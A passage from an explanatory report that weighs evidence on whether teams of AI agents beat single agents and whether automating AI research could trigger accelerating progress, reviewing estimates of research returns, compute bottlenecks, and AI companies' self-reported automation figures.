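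Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of computation. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each system the same total number of reasoning steps. The table shows average success rates for single agents and for the best and worst kind of team on each task.

| | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
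|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The proportional gain averaged −0.3 per cent across all tasks and kinds of team. The worst results mostly came from teams that joined their members' outputs without checking them. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The table only partly supports that threshold, because teams gained slightly on office tasks and hardly at all on command-line tasks. The software and command-line figures also come from only 20 problems each.

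The budgets may not have been fully equal. Single agents and teams with a leader had almost the same overall success rates, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used more tokens. Part of the gain in financial analysis may have come from this extra computation.

Other comparisons are less favourable to teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found that 53 of 123 apparent gains over a single answer disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a vote. In one of the studies, single answers were right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and a debate between five agents raised this to 71.5 per cent. But a vote on the same agents' first answers, before any debate, scored 74.7 per cent, so the debate lost about three points of the gain from voting.

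Debate can lower accuracy even when agents correct some of one another's mistakes. Suppose each round changes 20 per cent of wrong answers to right ones and 10 per cent of right answers to wrong ones. If 80 per cent of answers start out right, the first round corrects 4 per cent of all answers but makes 8 per cent wrong, so accuracy falls to 76 per cent. At these rates, debate raises accuracy only if fewer than two-thirds of answers start out right. This may be one reason teams help less when single agents already do well.

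In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts. Single agents matched or beat teams when both had the same number of thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of all the text in its context, which is close to Anthropic's reason for using teams.

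Dividing the evidence among agents doesn't guarantee a gain either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested a puzzle in which each agent saw only some of the clues, so that no agent could solve it alone. The debating agents failed to combine their clues and did worse than random guessing.

### Parallel search, dependent steps and λ

The financial task suited a team because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. To build an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. Each step depends on the one before, so three agents can't do them at once. In Kim and colleagues' example, the team assigned one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used its budget discussing them.

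Amdahl's law shows how much this affects λ, the duplication parameter. The table assumes that agents never duplicate work and that they communicate without overhead. The last row gives the λ implied by going from 10 agents to 20.

| Share of the work that agents can divide | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 10 agents, against one | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| Speed with 20 agents, against one | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 16.8 times |
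| Implied λ | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.87 |

Actual teams do worse because both problems occur in practice. Anthropic's early lead agents started as many as 50 helpers for simple questions, and helpers given vague instructions duplicated each other's searches. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts 24 turns of reasoning and discussion for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. In their tests of teams of up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven, and a stronger one did best with fewer. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that performance rises and then falls as agents are added, though accuracy on logical reasoning fell from the start.

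Nobody seems to have estimated λ for agents doing real research. Most of these experiments test whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computation among agents, whereas λ describes the effect of doubling the number of researchers when each has a full share of computing power. The experiments also put the whole team on one short problem. A thousand agents could work on a thousand separate research questions, which would waste much less effort unless copies of one model tended to choose the same questions. The λ for a whole field could therefore be much higher than the λ for a single task.

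The largest collective effort so far used about 10,000 agents. According to Sunehag, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that they had worked for 88 hours and proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message, so they apparently did most of their work between messages. One agent writing at the same average speed would have needed about a century to produce as much text. There was no comparison run with 1,000 or 5,000 agents, so we can't tell how much the last few thousand contributed.

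Sunehag points out that a group can achieve more than any of its members and still need more total work than a single system with their combined resources. For recursive self-improvement, the extra work may be worthwhile if using a group shortens the generation time. Anthropic cut the time for complex searches by up to 90 per cent by running agents and their tools in parallel.

Anthropic also describes a small case in which one agent improved the work of later agents. It repeatedly tested a faulty tool and rewrote the tool's instructions, and agents that used the new instructions finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time. Every later user of the tool could benefit with almost no extra work. But the same fault can't be fixed twice, so further gains would depend on finding others worth fixing.

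## AI systems that do AI research: the feedback loop under measurement

Anthropic's tool-testing agent, which sped up later agents by rewriting one set of instructions, is a small example of AI improving AI. AI companies want agents to do the whole job of building the next system. That would complete the feedback loop introduced with Jones's equation, in which better software lets the same chips run more or better artificial researchers, which then improve the software again.

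*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assesses the evidence that this could happen. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They expect AI to do most AI research within a few years. They think the evidence, though preliminary and mixed, suggests that an intelligence explosion is possible.

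Chan and colleagues base their case partly on the size of the potential workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens when they work on a research task for up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million artificial researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use none of this computing power to serve customers.

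### Estimating r from past progress

Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating progress depends on whether r is above 1. To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. They usually measure software by its training efficiency, which triples when a new method can train an equally good model with a third of the computing power.

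Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an early estimate in the 2025 Forethought report mentioned earlier by comparing the doubling times of efficiency in several areas of AI with the growth of research inputs. Their range was 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which compares estimates. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates software progress with computing power held constant, using a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

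Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published further estimates that year for Epoch AI, a research organisation, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort in three fields by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of publications. Their central estimate of r is 1.89 for language models (90 per cent credible interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues use these results to put the central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

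Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers on language misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections that designers of language models took from computer vision. They also had only one average growth rate of software quality for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. The average λ across the three fields is 1.40. They call values above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

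They also estimated r without counting papers. The efficiency of training language models roughly tripled every year, while OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96. But OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

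The best data come from computer chess, where Elo ratings record the quality of successive programs rather than a single average trend. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated an r of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish, which is not statistically significantly different from 1. They warn that dividing the growth of output by the growth of input probably overstates the returns substantially for chess. Eth and Davidson's range comes from that kind of division, so it may also be too high.

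Most of these estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more in large models than in small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to be lower if computing power stops growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tool use. Counting those could raise r.

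### What a tenfold speed-up assumes

Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all the research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, and nine doublings take 17 months.

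The timing depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster. A λ of 0.70 is more plausible than 1.40, since researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work.

The calculation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's simple correction assumes that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and doesn't grow. Extra researchers then contribute only through the remaining third, so r falls to a third of its estimated value. This puts all of their estimates below 1. The last column of the table applies the same correction to the figures that Chan and colleagues use.

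| | Chan and colleagues | λ and β both halved | Corrected for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| β | 1.01 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| r | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| Time for each doubling, against the one before | 0.76 times | 0.87 times | 1.46 times |
| Time for the ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 7.6 years |
| Time until progress is ten times faster | 17 months | 32 months | never |

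The projection is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace even though full automation might add millions of researchers at once. But including that jump in the model gives absurd results. With a λ of 1.40, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would immediately make progress about 400,000 times faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* traces the problem to the standard assumption that any number of researchers can usefully divide up the work. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time. The author still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but not for the reasons given in the standard models.

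### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Ho and Whitfill's correction assumes that extra researchers always help a little, even without extra computing power. Another common formula allows for a hard limit, which depends on a number, ρ, that describes how easily labour and computing power can substitute for each other. If ρ is below zero and the two inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour with computing power fixed can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). That factor is 32 when ρ is −0.2, 4 when it is −0.5 and 2 when it is −1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

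A reader objected in the post's comments that the ratio of labour to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. The post's author found this a convincing argument against the simple formula. It is less convincing if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the training runs of the most advanced models, because the number of such experiments they can run would then limit their work.

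In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their result depends on how large experiments have to be. If small experiments remain useful as frontier models grow, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so a company could make more progress by adding researchers alone. If experiments have to grow along with frontier models, the two are strong complements, and extra researchers soon run out of experiments to learn from. Chan and colleagues conclude from the available data that a software-driven explosion is not possible in the second case.

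More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more advanced model with the same chips. If experiments must grow in proportion to that model to remain useful, the company can run no more of them than before.

Evidence is mixed on whether useful experiments must be large. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think AI systems may themselves find better ways to do this. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Only a company with a great deal of computing power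 could run such a test near the frontier.

### Tasks that still need people

Some research tasks may remain hard to automate even if computing power is plentiful. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 90 per cent of the work instantaneous and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes at most ten times faster. Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

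Tadepalli applies this reasoning to AI research. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and models improvements in *capability* and *efficiency* separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

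A lasting acceleration needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the work it can already do, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Capability gains alone let AI take on a wider range of tasks, but the same computing power has to cover them all, so the company gains no additional AI labour.

How much human tasks limit the speed-up depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If no such substitution is possible, automating 90 per cent of tasks raises research effort at most tenfold, as in the example above. Tadepalli's central assumption allows some substitution. For example, a company might compensate for having few good ideas by testing many mediocre ones. Automating 90 per cent of tasks could then raise research effort up to about 370-fold if computing power were unlimited.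 The share of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to the speed-up unless we also know how much the other tasks limit it.

Tadepalli then estimates whether each kind of improvement has been fast enough. The computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. This gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1.

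The estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. This gives returns of 3.45, far above the threshold. If these figures are right, the number of artificial researchers a company can afford is more likely to limit progress than the range of tasks they can do.

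Neither estimate is precise. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both kinds of improvement were fast enough for an explosion, and in 80 per cent, efficiency had the lower returns. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

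The model makes strong simplifications. It assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but actual systems fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and even a mild shortage of experiments could push the returns to efficiency from 1.07 to below 1. On the other hand, the model has no separate role for AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could bring large gains.

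### Data and months-long training runs

AI developers have mostly trained language models on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers increasingly have models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an agent can change a piece of code and measure the result. In biology, learning from real experiments is often slower and more expensive. AI might therefore make accelerating progress in AI research while advancing much more slowly in other fields.

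Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for some models. In the 17-month projection, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only two weeks, so several doublings at that pace would have to happen within one training run of today's length. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so companies could shorten their runs. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to train the same model in half the time can't also use that gain to train a better model.

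Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly with further training, which takes less time than training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this can yield. If every large advance needs a new model, each generation takes at least as long as a training run, and progress can't keep speeding up as their projection describes.

### Feedback through chips and revenue

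AI could also help design chips and build factories, and companies can spend their revenue on more computers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model how advances in one field help research in others, and how a growing economy pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these combined feedbacks are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

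Two feedback loops can accelerate together even if each would fade alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the flow of new software ideas by 0.7 per cent and the flow of new chip ideas by 0.4 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips raises the flow of chip ideas by 0.7 per cent and software ideas by 0.4 per cent. Progress in software alone fades, because the flow of ideas grows more slowly than the technology improves. But if both technologies improve by 1 per cent, the flow of ideas in each rises by 1.1 per cent, and progress accelerates.

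Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years, which, as in other such models, means only that growth becomes extremely fast. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent, better chip technology at 65 per cent, and building more chips at 80 per cent. These are rough judgements rather than measurements. The two hardware loops are slower because they have to wait for new factories.

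### What AI companies report about their own research

The companies building these systems publish some figures on how much of the work AI does. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reports, according to Chan and colleagues, that AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

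Both figures are self-reported. For the second, Anthropic's staff divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or use them in other models.

Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If the 26 per cent of work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest of the work, or smaller, because they have to check what it produces.

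*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of the speed-up from AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures are all self-reported, and they measure different things. Engineers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, especially if some of the extra code wasn't worth the effort of writing before.

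Tests of research ability give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In another trial, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference.

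These abilities are improving quickly. Chan and colleagues note that METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete research projects that take people several months. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is more sceptical. Its author expects AI to become reliable at many tasks it rarely manages today, and far better than people at writing code, but expects software development to face largely the same constraints as now.

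### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use these reports to estimate whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, tripling training efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. They take r to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

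With an r of 1, research effort has to triple whenever efficiency triples, or progress slows. Each additional point must therefore make AI research roughly 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the speed-ups engineers report that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points raise research effort by about 85 per cent, well short of tripling it. They conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain acceleration at present, but that it is getting stronger.

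The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, though these don't all cover the same kinds of improvement. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the required gain would be about 7 per cent per point, which AI would already have passed. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year instead, r would be about 0.83 and the required gain would be about 18 per cent per point.

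Research effort is just as uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share was large by then, research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year and r is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume, but if it was still tiny, their figure could be about right. No AI company has published how it divides research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

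Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might not last. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's computing needs to almost nothing would roughly double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new model designs, which take longer to test.
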